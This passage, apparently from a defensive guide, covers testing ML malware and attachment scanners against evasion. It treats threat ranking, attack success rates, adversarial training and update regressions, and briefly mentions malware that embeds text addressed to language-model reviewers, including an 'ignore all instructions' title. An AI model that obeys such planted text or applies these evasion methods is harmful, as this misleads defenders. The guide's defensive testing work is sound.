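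In November 2025, Google reported at least five malware families that use AI to change themselves and hide from defenders, according to *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025). One MITRE catalogue describes LAMEHUG, malware attributed to a Russian state-backed group, which has a language model write its commands on the infected computer. MITRE says only that this may make the malware harder to detect. In October, MITRE added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its separate catalogue of conventional attacks (*Updates*, 2026).

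SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the security company Huntress recovered a script after a break-in. The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials and used the script to map the victim's users and computers. The script had a placeholder server name, far too many colours and "100% Working" in its title. Because it was a one-off, no signature would match it, though a learned detector might still have recognised it.

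Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI. Only 12 of them (3%) reached computers in everyday use, according to *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026). Unit 42's report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), argues that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code before it runs, but Palo Alto Networks sells such detection. The 3% is also not a success rate for attacks, because malware collections include prototypes that nobody sent to a victim, and a careful attacker can remove the signs linking a sample to AI.

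Attempts to mislead AI analysts have also evidently continued since Check Point found the crude text in 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an October article from Cisco's threat-intelligence team Talos, uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for the techniques that malware authors are developing against automated analysis.

This is enough for the company to raise its estimate of how many freshly written files the attachment scanner will receive. The share that will get through depends on the company's own product, so measuring it requires a test.

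### Cost estimates expire

Estimates of what AI-assisted evasion costs should include a date, because the price of using AI models has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Across all the scores, the yearly drop ranged from a factor of nine to a factor of 900. The fastest drops were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

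*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of five- to ten-fold a year. Even at five-fold a year, a six-month-old estimate of model fees is more than double the current price. At 40-fold a year, it is more than six times the current price.

Model fees are only part of what an attacker pays, however. Suppose she pays $1 to have a PDF rewritten and sent, 60 cents for the model and 40 cents for the email account. If the model's price falls tenfold, the total falls only to 46 cents. Cheaper models also don't increase the number of test files (say, fifty) she can send before the company closes her account. This is a good reason to prefer defences that restrict feedback over ones that only make the attacker compute more.

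### A ranking rule

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the costs of both attack and defence, with people's time counted. MITRE advises teams to rank possible attacks by likelihood and severity. A simple rule can combine these ideas using four numbers for each entry:

- **c**, the attacker's cost per attempt. Testers can record their hours and expenses when they rehearse the attack.
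- **n**, the number of attempts a year. It comes from the company's logs, corrected for attempts that got through. For attacks the company has never seen, it has to come from incident reports and judgement.
- **s**, the share of attempts that get past the whole product. It comes from tests or, until those exist, from published experiments whose attacker had similar knowledge and feedback.
- **h**, the average harm from one success. The finance department can estimate it from past incidents, remembering that employees ignore many of the malicious files they receive.

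The expected yearly harm is then n × s × h.

The formula omits the attacker's cost because that cost already affects n, and dividing the harm by it would count it twice. An attacker who pays c per attempt pays c / s per success. If c / s is more than a success is worth to her, or far more than another route to the same goal would cost, the company should lower its estimate of n.

Most of these numbers will be rough, so it helps to calculate a low and a high estimate of the yearly harm. If the company expects 200 AI-rewritten PDFs a year, puts the harm at $2,000 per delivered file, and thinks the success rate could be from 2% to 30%, the yearly harm is between $8,000 and $120,000. An entry with a range this wide should be tested early, because the result could change what the company does about it.

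### Ten capabilities for the attachment scanner

The fictional company sorts its entries into three groups, divided at $50,000 and $10,000 of expected yearly harm. For "must resist", it sets a limit on the attack success rate and rejects any product that exceeds it. For "measure and report", it requires a new measurement for each version but sets no limit. For "accept and monitor", it runs no regular test and watches for a named warning sign. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the evidence column uses MITRE's labels where they fit.

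| What the attacker does | Best evidence | Cost per attempt | Attempts × success × harm | Yearly harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a PDF from a hijacked supplier account that skips the scanner | Happened to the company last year | $500 | 4 × 90% × $40,000 | $144,000 | Must resist |
| Adds text or pages | Realized in spam | $1 | 400 × 15% × $2,000 | $120,000 | Must resist |
| Alters a logo or shows wording as a picture | Realized on phishing pages | $2 | 300 × 10% × $2,000 | $60,000 | Must resist |
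| Gets a supplier's real invoices labelled malicious | Demonstrated with programs and apps | $300 | 0.5 × 70% × $150,000 | $52,500 | Must resist |
| Removes wording or links that look suspicious | Demonstrated on network traffic | $3 | 100 × 20% × $2,000 | $40,000 | Measure and report |
| Has AI rewrite the PDF for each recipient | Realized with scripts | $1 | 200 × 10% × $2,000 | $40,000 | Measure and report |
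| Trains a surrogate and optimises a PDF against it | Demonstrated by Kaspersky on malware | $400 | 5 × 50% × $10,000 | $25,000 | Measure and report (disputed) |
| Adds text addressed to the language-model reviewer | Tried in real malware; failed | $1 | 100 × 10% × $2,000 | $20,000 | Measure and report |
| Disguises the file type to reach the wrong scanner | Demonstrated on Gmail | $50 | 10 × 30% × $2,000 | $6,000 | Accept and monitor |
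| Floods the analysts with harmless files | Untried | $200 | 1 × 30% × $10,000 | $3,000 | Accept and monitor |

The company can defend against the most harmful capability on the list, which has nothing to do with the model, by scanning attachments from trusted senders too. This will probably do more good than any improvement to the detector.

The supplier-invoice attack ranks fourth even though no criminal is known to have carried it out. The company expects only one attempt every two years, but a successful one would block a main supplier's invoices until the next monthly update. If the company waited for an incident before acting, the first sign would be an unpaid supplier, and by then the bad labels would already be in the model. Sending real invoices through each new version is also a cheap defence.

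For the two accepted entries, the warning signs are delivered files whose contents don't match their names, and a review queue that grows for three days in a row. A single occurrence of either would be reason to recalculate.

The company's engineers disagree about the surrogate entry. One wants to move it down to "accept and monitor" because each success costs the attacker $800, at $400 per attempt and a 50% success rate, while padding gets a file through for about $7 and AI rewriting for $10. Even if the company cut padding's success rate to 1%, padding would still cost only $100 per success. No sensible attacker would train a surrogate while those cheaper methods still worked, and nobody has caught a criminal doing it.

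Her colleague wants to move it up to "must resist". He points out that the $400 figure is based on an attacker who builds the surrogate to use against a handful of companies. The vendor sells the same model to thousands of customers, and adapted it from one that anybody can download. If the surrogate costs $4,000 to build and the attacker uses it against 1,000 companies, it costs $4 per company, or about $8 per success, which is competitive with padding. The lack of known cases doesn't reassure him either, because a file optimised to look harmless is the kind that analysts never see.

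He is right that the cost depends on reuse, which the first engineer left out. But he assumes that a file optimised against the surrogate will get past many customers' scanners, despite their different thresholds and other layers of defence, and nobody has checked that. The entry belongs under "measure and report" until somebody does. The vendor could optimise a set of PDFs against the public model and test them under several customers' settings. If about half still got through under every customer's settings, the entry should move up to "must resist".

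## Testing a detector against each capability

Eight of the ten capabilities in the attachment scanner's ranking need a measured success rate, and so far the company has only estimates. The padding entry, "adds any amount of text to a PDF without breaking its link", is a good first test because the change is easy to make and check.

### From an entry to a test

The tester collects malicious PDFs, all newer than the model's training data, and runs them through the scanner unmodified. Suppose the scanner blocks 200 out of 260. Only those 200 go into the test, since the other 60 got through without padding.

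The entry's other fields set the rules for the test. The tester may add text and pages but may not remove anything or change the link. After each attempt, the tester learns only whether the file arrived, so the attack program must ignore the scanner's score even if the lab copy displays one. The tester has fifty attempts per file.

Within those rules, the tester runs the strongest attack available. This usually means running several attacks and counting a file as an evasion if any of them succeeds within the fifty attempts. Random padding is a useful baseline to run alongside an attack that uses a surrogate to choose its text.

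All of these tests run on a closed network, with the fake sign-in page hosted on a lab machine. The tester should also switch off the telemetry that sends files back to the vendor, or the test files could end up in the vendor's training data.

The tester then opens every file that got through and checks that the link still leads to the sign-in page. This check takes more work for programs. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) installed the original and modified versions of each Android app on a real phone, had a program tap through both in the same order, and compared their error logs and their calls to the Android system. *Tarallo* (2025) describes running original and modified Windows malware five times each in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running suspicious programs. Repeated runs help because some malware behaves differently between runs.

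It also helps to test a control copy of each file, processed the same way but without the attack's changes. Scano and colleagues found that two of the apps that failed their check also broke when unpacked and rebuilt without any changes, so the attack wasn't the cause. In another experiment, they sent malware to the roughly 70 scanners on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps, 22% flagged the same apps with only a new signature, and 13% flagged them after the full attack. Without the re-signed copies, they would have attributed the whole drop to the attack. For PDFs, the equivalent control is to open and resave each file without adding any text.

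### Success rate and budget

The attack success rate is the share of originally detected malicious samples that evade after modification, within a stated budget. For a budget B and N originally detected samples,

ASR(B) = (samples that evade within B and still work) / N

Suppose 16 of the 200 padded PDFs arrive on the first attempt, but the padding has broken the link in six of them. That leaves ten evasions, or 5%. With more attempts, the invented results look like this:

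| Attempts allowed per file | Working evasions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 24 | 12% |
| 20 | 30 | 15% |
| 50 | 34 | 17% |

The tester should report all four rows, because attackers differ in how many attempts they can make. The first row applies to a criminal who sends each file once, and the last applies to one with a mailbox behind the scanner.

The budget can also be the size of the change. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) plots the detection rates of Windows malware detectors against the number of bytes that an attack changed or added, from a few bytes to several megabytes. It then reduces each curve to the area under it, which makes detectors easy to rank but hides how large a change must be before a detector starts to fail.

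A detector that withstands small changes to its input may fail against larger ones. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, trained a Windows malware detector to withstand small changes to its input values. Attacks that made changes four times as large succeeded 70% of the time against it, compared with 9% against a detector trained on changes of that size.

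The success rate also leaves out everything the detector missed to begin with. If a detector catches a share d of unmodified malware, the share it misses when every sample is modified is

(1 − d) + d × ASR

A product that catches 95% and has an attack success rate of 20% misses 24% in total. One that catches 60% and has an attack success rate of 10% misses 46%, though it would rank better in a table of attack success rates.

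Two products should be tested on the same files. If each is tested only on malware it already detects, the weaker product gets an easier test, because it detects only the obvious files. Li and colleagues used only malware that all nine of their detectors caught, at three fixed false positive rates. This makes the comparison fair, but those files are the easiest to detect, so the attack success rates are probably lower than they would be on typical malware.

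### REPLICANT

An attack has two parts that are easy to confuse: the set of permitted changes, and the strategy for choosing among them. Researchers often introduce a new set and a new strategy together, and if the attack works well, nobody can tell which of the two was responsible. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, separated them by giving competing strategies the same changes to choose from. (One older strategy couldn't cope with the full set and got a smaller one.)

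The attacker could change malware by adding pieces of code from benign Android apps. There were between 1,739 and 4,804 usable pieces, depending on the features the attacker worked with. The targets were seven detectors, including DRMD and HCC from the active-learning experiment described earlier, each trained on three feature sets that ranged from 379 to 11,912 features. Each attacker could submit a sample up to 20 times and learned only whether the detector classified it as malicious.

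REPLICANT is a program that learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. At every step it either adds a piece of code or submits the app. During training it gains 100 points for an evasion and usually loses one point for each added piece and each failed submission, so it learns to evade with few changes and few queries. It learns its strategy against a surrogate trained on different apps from the target, then applies that strategy to the target.

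McFadden and colleagues tried all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. On average, REPLICANT evaded the target with 78.8% of the malware, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier strategy. Choosing pieces at random achieved 59.4%, so the permitted changes alone were enough for most of the success. A tester who used the random strategy would have understated the evasion rate by about 19 percentage points but still found these detectors easy to evade.

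They also tried a less demanding attack, in which REPLICANT evaded the surrogate and the attacker sent the finished samples to the target without adjusting them. Only 43.3% of the samples evaded the target.

| How the surrogate differs from the target | REPLICANT adapts to the target | Finished samples sent once |
|---|---|---|
| Different training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Also a different type of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
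| Also different features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Different detector, features and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of all combinations | 78.8% | 43.3% |

Much of the gap between the columns arises because a finished sample is tried only once, while REPLICANT can add more code after each failure. REPLICANT needed up to three queries on average to overtake the finished samples, so learning the strategy may bring little benefit to an outsider who gets only one or two tries. This supports the earlier case for restricting feedback. It also means that a vendor who tests with a fixed folder of evasive files is testing against the weaker attacker.

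The 78.8% success rate is an imperfect estimate of real danger. McFadden and colleagues calculated beforehand how each piece of code changes an app's features and ran the attack on those calculated features. They don't report running the modified apps. They also tested only malware that all the detectors caught, although the detectors missed 63.8% of unmodified malware from the year after their training. When they required more antivirus engines to agree before labelling an app as malware, the success rate rose to 94.1%, partly because the attacker's surrogates were better.

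### Training on the attacks

When a detector fails a test, the defender can use the samples that evaded it for adversarial training to improve the detector. McFadden and colleagues did this in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new white-box version of REPLICANT against the current detector, added the samples that evaded it to the training data, and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened other detectors with APG, a white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

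They then ran both white-box attacks on both groups of detectors. The table gives averages over the seven detectors.

| Detectors hardened with | Success of white-box REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening a detector with REPLICANT protected it better against both REPLICANT and APG than hardening it with APG did. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of REPLICANT's samples. REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it learns, whereas APG always makes the same choice in the same situation and so produces similar samples.

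The bottom row also shows how a vendor could mislead itself or its customers. If it hardened its detectors with APG and tested them only with APG, it would report an attack success rate of 35.6%, while a different strategy limited to the same changes would succeed 62.4% of the time.

Averages can also mislead. APG still evaded HCC 51.2% of the time after HCC was hardened with REPLICANT. The hardening also reduced ordinary accuracy, with the average F1 score in the first month of testing falling from 80.4 to 74.8.

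### When the attacker's set grows

Those results assume that the attacker and the defender have the same list of changes. To test a mismatch, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again using only half of the code pieces. White-box REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half. The researchers then gave the attacker the missing pieces in five steps, without retraining the detectors. With the whole set, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time.

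Hardening with APG gave 49.5% at the start and 96.1% at the end, when the attacker had every capability. By then, REPLICANT's large advantage as a training tool had almost disappeared.

The missing half contained no new kind of attack. Every piece was still benign code that an attacker adds to an app, so all of them would fit under one entry in a capability list. A defender could have written "adds code from benign apps", tested it, recorded 8.7% and believed that the entry was covered. A low success rate after adversarial training applies to the particular changes the tester tried, and a real attacker can usually find others. (A monotone detector such as MalSets avoids this problem for additions.)

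A tester can estimate the size of this problem by withholding some changes from the vendor. For the padding entry, the vendor might harden its model with text from company reports and news articles, while the tester reserves text from legal contracts and product manuals. If attacks succeed 4% of the time with the familiar text and 40% with the reserved text, the model has learned to recognise the familiar padding but is still weak against the capability. The tester needs to replace the reserved text once the vendor has seen it.

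Holding changes back can't reveal a capability that nobody has thought of. The rise from 8.7% to 91.3% also doesn't show how much a missing entry would matter for another product, because McFadden and colleagues chose to remove half the set and tested only Android detectors. But the rise is a reason to treat every robustness figure as conditional on its list of capabilities, and to print that list next to the figure.

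### Weak attacks and broken code

If a test finds few evasions, either the detector is strong or the attack was poor, so the attack's code is the first thing to check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. AttackBench gave each implementation the same limit on computation and scored it by how close its results came to the best that any implementation achieved at each size of change to the image. A score of 100% means that no other implementation did better at any size.

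The well-known attack APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the public library ART. *AttackBench* (2024) traces the gap to one setting: ART's version restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the computation before it could look for smaller changes. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's version still fooled the classifier on 98.8% of images, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have thought the code was fine.

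Using the original authors' code doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another of the benchmark's tests, the original version of APGD scored 36.2% and a library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because the two measured the attack's progress differently. No attack was best everywhere, so it's worth running several. AttackBench didn't cover malware, so its rankings may not carry over, but malware testers also use libraries of attack code and can make the same mistakes.

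Li and colleagues show a simple way to check whether a low evasion rate comes from broken attack code. MalGuise, an attack that rewrites parts of working Windows programs, evaded their undefended detector only 13% of the time. They then ran the same code against a detector from the original MalGuise paper, and it evaded that detector over 90% of the time, close to the published figure. The code worked, so the 13% reflected how well the attack suited their detector.

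The 13% evasion rate didn't mean that the detector was robust, because it came from one attack with a limited search, and a better attack might succeed more often. An attack that directly altered the detector's input values evaded it 100% of the time, and did the same against the versions that Li and colleagues had trained to resist MalGuise. That rate is probably too high for a real attacker, because there may be no working program with those altered values.

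### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack can also run correctly but fail because nobody adjusted it to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for, or adjusted to, the particular defence under test. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes how defences fared once researchers began to insist on adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by targeting the statistic each method relied on. Later work broke seven of nine defences from a single conference, and then 13 more. Most of these defences protected image classifiers, and their designers had published tests in which the defences withstood attack.

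Adjusting an attack to a detector can be simple. The neural network that came second in Ponte and colleagues' ranking of 30 detectors reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a program. Some of their attacks added megabytes of harmless content, much of which the network never read. The network scored 0.79 out of 1 for robustness, almost the same as the winner, and Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that the short reading window may have helped. An adaptive tester would have placed the added content within that window.

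Some of the other detectors in that ranking come with mathematical guarantees against small changes. They were too slow to attack directly, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with samples made to fool other detectors. REPLICANT's results suggest that this is a much easier test. Four of these detectors ranked third to sixth for robustness, with scores from 0.52 to 0.62, which a direct attack would probably have lowered.

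Testers also have to aim their attacks at the outcome a real attacker wants. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines image classifiers that add decoy categories. Standard attacks stop once they push an image into a decoy, which does the defender no harm, so the classifier appears more robust than it is. An attack on the attachment scanner succeeds only if a working malicious PDF reaches the inbox. An attack program that stops when the PDF model's score falls below the threshold might miss a second check that still blocks the file, or a route that avoids the model.

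*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) cites a review that still found non-adaptive tests, weak attackers and threat models picked to suit the defence. The paper also points out that researchers hold defences to a harder standard than attacks, because an attack only has to work once while a defence has to stop every attack. That is unfair to researchers who build defences, but a company defending its mail gateway faces the same requirement.

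### Samples that don't work and data that is too old

Broken samples cause the opposite error, making the attacker look stronger than she is. Scano and colleagues retested AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that adds benign code to Android malware. 84% of the samples evaded one detector, but only 28 of 50 modified apps still behaved like the originals. They therefore estimated the real success rate at about 48%. This estimate assumes that apps that evade the detector break as often as the rest, which they didn't check.

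They had similar trouble with APG. Its designers had reasoned that adding code that never runs leaves the malware's behaviour unchanged, but the published program produced only four installable apps from 100 attempts against DREBIN, and none of the four ran. After two repairs, all 50 apps checked ran without errors, but at least 12 no longer made the same system calls as the originals. REPLICANT's code pieces come from the same line of research, so its 78.8% might also fall if someone built and ran every app.

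Most earlier researchers had checked only that a few modified apps installed and opened. All 100 of the repaired apps would have passed that check.

The choice of test data can make a detector look better than it is, even when nobody attacks it. Ponte and colleagues randomly split a collection of programs from 2017 and earlier into training and test sets. A neural network called MalConv had an F1 score of 0.99 on the test set but only 0.52 on programs from 2019 to 2022. Some of the drop may be due to the newer programs coming from a different source, but a random split also lets a model train on files closely related to those in its test set, which it can't do with malware that hasn't been written yet.

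Testing with old samples also makes attacks look weaker. REPLICANT succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the same year as the detector's training data, about 79% on malware from the following year, and 89.4% on malware from the year after that. Newer malware was already harder for the detectors to recognise, so it took less work to disguise.

### Ten evasions in 200

Even a well-run test covers only a sample of the files an attacker could send. The ten evasions on the first attempt give a success rate of 5%, but another 200 PDFs might have produced 7 or 14. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives an interval of roughly 3% to 9% for ten evasions in 200 files. If the true rate were 9%, a test of 200 files would produce ten or fewer evasions only about one time in forty.

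The width of the interval can change a decision. The ranking assumed that 15% of padded PDFs get through. With 340 blocked files in last year's log, a rate of 5% implies about 358 attempts and $36,000 of yearly harm, which is below the company's $50,000 threshold for "must resist". But at 9% the harm would be about $67,000, so the company shouldn't downgrade the entry yet. For the whole interval to lie below 5%, there could be no more than three evasions in 200.

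A result of zero evasions also needs a confidence interval. If the true evasion rate is p, the chance of seeing no evasions in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A vendor that reports no evasions in 300 files has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Li and colleagues' smallest test set had 54 files, so a result of no evasions would still have been compatible with a rate of about 5%.

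Checks on whether samples work have the same problem. Scano and colleagues found that 28 of 50 apps worked, which gives an interval of about 42% to 69%. Even if AdvDroidZero's uncorrected success rate of 84% were exact, its corrected rate could be between about 36% and 58%.

These formulas assume that the files are independent. If the 200 PDFs came from only five phishing campaigns, and all ten evasions came from one of them, the test would in effect have sampled five campaigns, and the uncertainty would be much wider than 3% to 9%. The tester should say how many campaigns or malware families the files came from. The interval also accounts only for chance in which files were chosen. McFadden and colleagues repeated their experiment ten times and put REPLICANT's average at 78.8%, give or take 1.2 points, but that margin doesn't account for an attacker with different code pieces.

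Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who sends twenty unrelated files to the finance department will probably get at least one past the detector, even though each file has only a 5% chance.

Attempts are often not independent when the attacker keeps modifying the same file. By this formula, 20 attempts should have got about 128 of the 200 PDFs through the scanner, but in the invented results only 30 did. Some PDFs need very little padding, while others contain something so suspicious that no amount of padding helps. AdvDroidZero's results have the same pattern. It evaded one detector with 65% of samples within ten queries. If each further ten queries had offered the same chance, it would have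 reached 88% after 20 and 98% after 40, but Scano and colleagues measured 80% and 84%.

Estimating an attacker's success over many attempts from the success rate of a single attempt can give a figure that is too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and twenty copies of the same invoice sent to twenty employees will probably all arrive or all be blocked. The tester can avoid guessing by running the attack for as many attempts as the capability's entry allows and reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

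## Repeating the tests at every model update

A test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. The attachment scanner's next monthly model can miss files that the old one caught, even if it is more accurate overall. Software developers call this a regression, and they guard against it with a regression pipeline, a series of automatic checks that run before a new version ships. A vendor can add adversarial tests to that pipeline.

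A full set of attacks may take days to run, while developers may build several versions in one day, so the vendor has to run the quick tests often and the slow ones rarely.

| Stage | When it happens | What the vendor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | On every build, in minutes | Runs stored evasive samples, recent malware and harmless files through the new build | Attacks nobody has stored |
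| Fresh attacks | Before each release, over a night or a few days | Attacks the candidate model with the automated test for each capability | Changes that aren't on the capability list |
| Expert testing | Every quarter and after a redesign | Has people look for new capabilities and adapt attacks to new defences | Flaws that appear between sessions |
| Staged rollout | After a candidate passes | Releases it to a few customers, then to more | Evasions that nobody notices |

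### From a new build to every customer

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that antivirus products often combine signatures with learned models. The vendor should switch off the signatures for the replay, because they could catch every stored sample on their own, and the replay would then not test the model.

The vendor should run fresh attacks against both the current version and the candidate, using the same original files, attack program and query budget. If the attack success rate rises from 12% to 18%, the vendor knows that the new model caused the increase, rather than a change in the test.

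Once a candidate passes, the vendor can run it in shadow mode, where it scores real attachments but the old model still decides what to block. The 2019 US patent *Deployment of machine learning models for discernment of threats* describes a similar comparison, in which software finds files that two versions of a model classify differently, then analyses each mismatch to decide how to handle the file. For the attachment scanner, the most urgent mismatches are files that the old model would block and the new one would deliver.

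The vendor then switches on the new model for perhaps 1% of customers. Suppose these customers receive 30,000 harmless attachments a day, and the old model wrongly blocked about 30 of them. If the new model blocks 60, the vendor will probably notice within a day, because chance alone would rarely push the number above about 41. It is much harder to notice if the new model lets through ten more malicious PDFs a day, since the people who receive them may not report any. It therefore makes sense to keep the old model running in the background during the rollout and have analysts check the attachments on which the two models disagree.

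If an update goes wrong, the vendor needs to be able to restore the old model together with its threshold and rules. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) gives the example of a system that flags a web address if the model's score is above 0.9, or if it is above 0.5 and the address is on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the second rule starts flagging more of them even though nobody has edited it. Restoring only the model or only the rules could leave the product running an untested combination.

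Updates that don't touch the model need the same care. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small, faulty file of detection settings that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand. The company later found that a bug in its automatic validator had let the file through, and it promised to release such updates in stages. No attacker or retrained model was involved. The equivalent for the attachment scanner's vendor would be a new threshold, allowlist or parser setting, which the pipeline should install on test machines before any customer gets it.

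### Why replay rewards memorising

A replay score can improve every month without the product becoming harder to evade. When a stored sample gets through, developers usually add it to the training data. The next build then catches it, but the model may have learned to recognise that file rather than the evasion technique it uses.

In an extreme example, *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) describes an attack that uses neural networks to generate evasive malware samples. A random forest detector, which combines many decision trees, caught all of the samples after five rounds of retraining on them. The attacker then retrained the generator against the updated detector, which caught only 0.29% of the new samples.

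The result depended heavily on the attack. In the same test, the detector caught 17% of the new samples from an older generator, MalGAN, and 100% of those from another, Mal-LSGAN. A vendor that generated its new samples only with Mal-LSGAN would have concluded that retraining had solved the problem.

Replaying stored samples is not a substitute for fresh attacks, although keeping the samples out of the training data helps. Each stored sample was made to evade an older model. A new model may catch it simply because the new model has different weaknesses, as with the finished samples that McFadden and colleagues sent to new detectors.

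Replay is still worth running because its failures are easy to interpret. If a stored sample gets through, an attacker who has kept a copy can use it without any new work. Old malware also stays in circulation. Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for several years, and new variants of them keep appearing.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a sample that the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong. For N samples, the negative flip rate is

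NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

where xᵢ is a sample, yᵢ is its true label, and the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new model corrects. The new model's accuracy equals the old accuracy plus the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can rise while many individual files get worse.

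Yan, Xiong and colleagues showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) that flips can happen even when a developer makes no substantive change. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their labels differed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of all images with no gain in accuracy.

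The problem also occurs in malware detection. Krisiloff, who worked at the security company FireEye, retrained a Windows malware detector on its recent mistakes. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model misclassified 246 files (0.12% of the test set) that the old one had got right. When he instead kept the old model's decision trees and added 100 more, there were only 113 such files, and accuracy was no lower, at 99.34%.

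Ghiani and colleagues measured flips over repeated updates of Android malware detectors. They studied continual learning, which updates a model mainly with new data because retraining on everything eventually takes too many resources. They updated each detector with three months of apps at a time and, after each update, compared its verdicts with the previous version's.

Depending on the detector and method, up to 3–6% of malware went from detected to missed after an update. In the main experiments, the neural networks were mostly at the lower end of that range and the simpler linear models at the upper end. Updates that also used all the old data caused fewer of these flips, 1.2% for the neural network on the ELSA dataset and 0.5% on TESSERACT. A vendor that can retrain on all its data should therefore expect fewer flips, but still some.

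### Penalising changes of verdict

A vendor could eliminate negative flips by never changing the model, but then it would never correct the old mistakes either. Positive-congruent training, the method that Yan and colleagues proposed, tries to preserve mainly the old model's correct verdicts. During training, a model normally adjusts itself to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Positive-congruent training adds a second term:

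loss = L(y, f(x)) + λ · [α + β · 1(old model correct)] · ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term grows as the new model's output f(x) moves away from the old model's. Every sample gets the weight α, samples that the old model classified correctly get an extra β, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

Suppose the model has one output, and the old model correctly classified a malicious PDF with an output of 4. With λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a new output of 1 incurs a penalty of 1.5 × ½ × 3² = 6.75. If the old model had misclassified the file, the penalty for the same change would be only 4.5. The new model's output can still change if that reduces the rest of the training loss enough to offset the penalty.

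This roughly halved the flips in many of Ghiani and colleagues' experiments. With one continual learning method, the share of ELSA malware that flipped fell from 3.46% to 1.76%, and with another from 3.40% to 1.19%.

The penalty can also make a detector worse. On TESSERACT, adding it to the second method reduced flips from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the overall detection rate fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. Customers would have seen fewer old threats come back but more malware get through. False alarms fell too, so part of the change may be that the detector became less likely to label anything malicious. Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate would help separate this from the penalty's other effects. Ponte and colleagues do this for most of the detectors in their ranking by setting each one's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

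The α term probably caused the lower detection rate, because it pulls the new model towards the old one even where the old one was wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a related risk in image classifiers, where protecting the classes a model already knows may leave it poorly fitted to new ones. Security vendors update their models mainly because of new kinds of attack, so they should check the detection rate on recent malware whenever they use such a penalty.

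Another option is to leave the old detector in place and add to it. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) propose EXE-scanner, an add-on that works in a chain with an existing Windows malware detector. An add-on that can only block additional files can't cause a negative flip on malware. But it can still block harmless files, and adding another one every few months would eventually bring false positives to the limit.

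### When robustness regresses

An updated model can match the old model's verdicts on all ordinary malware and still be easier to evade. A robustness negative flip is an evasive sample that the old model caught and the updated model misses. Testers can count these flips in the replay stage by running the same stored samples through both versions.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, use a stricter definition that suits fresh attacks:

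RNF = (1/N) Σ 1[f_old(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ and f_new(x″ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here x′ᵢ is the result of attacking the old model with sample i, and x″ᵢ is the result of attacking the new one. The sample counts as a flip if the old model withstood its attack and the new model didn't. Because the attacker adapts to each model, this version of the test can find weaknesses that no stored sample exposes. But if the tester's attack misses a weakness in the old model and finds it in the new one, the weakness will look new when it isn't.

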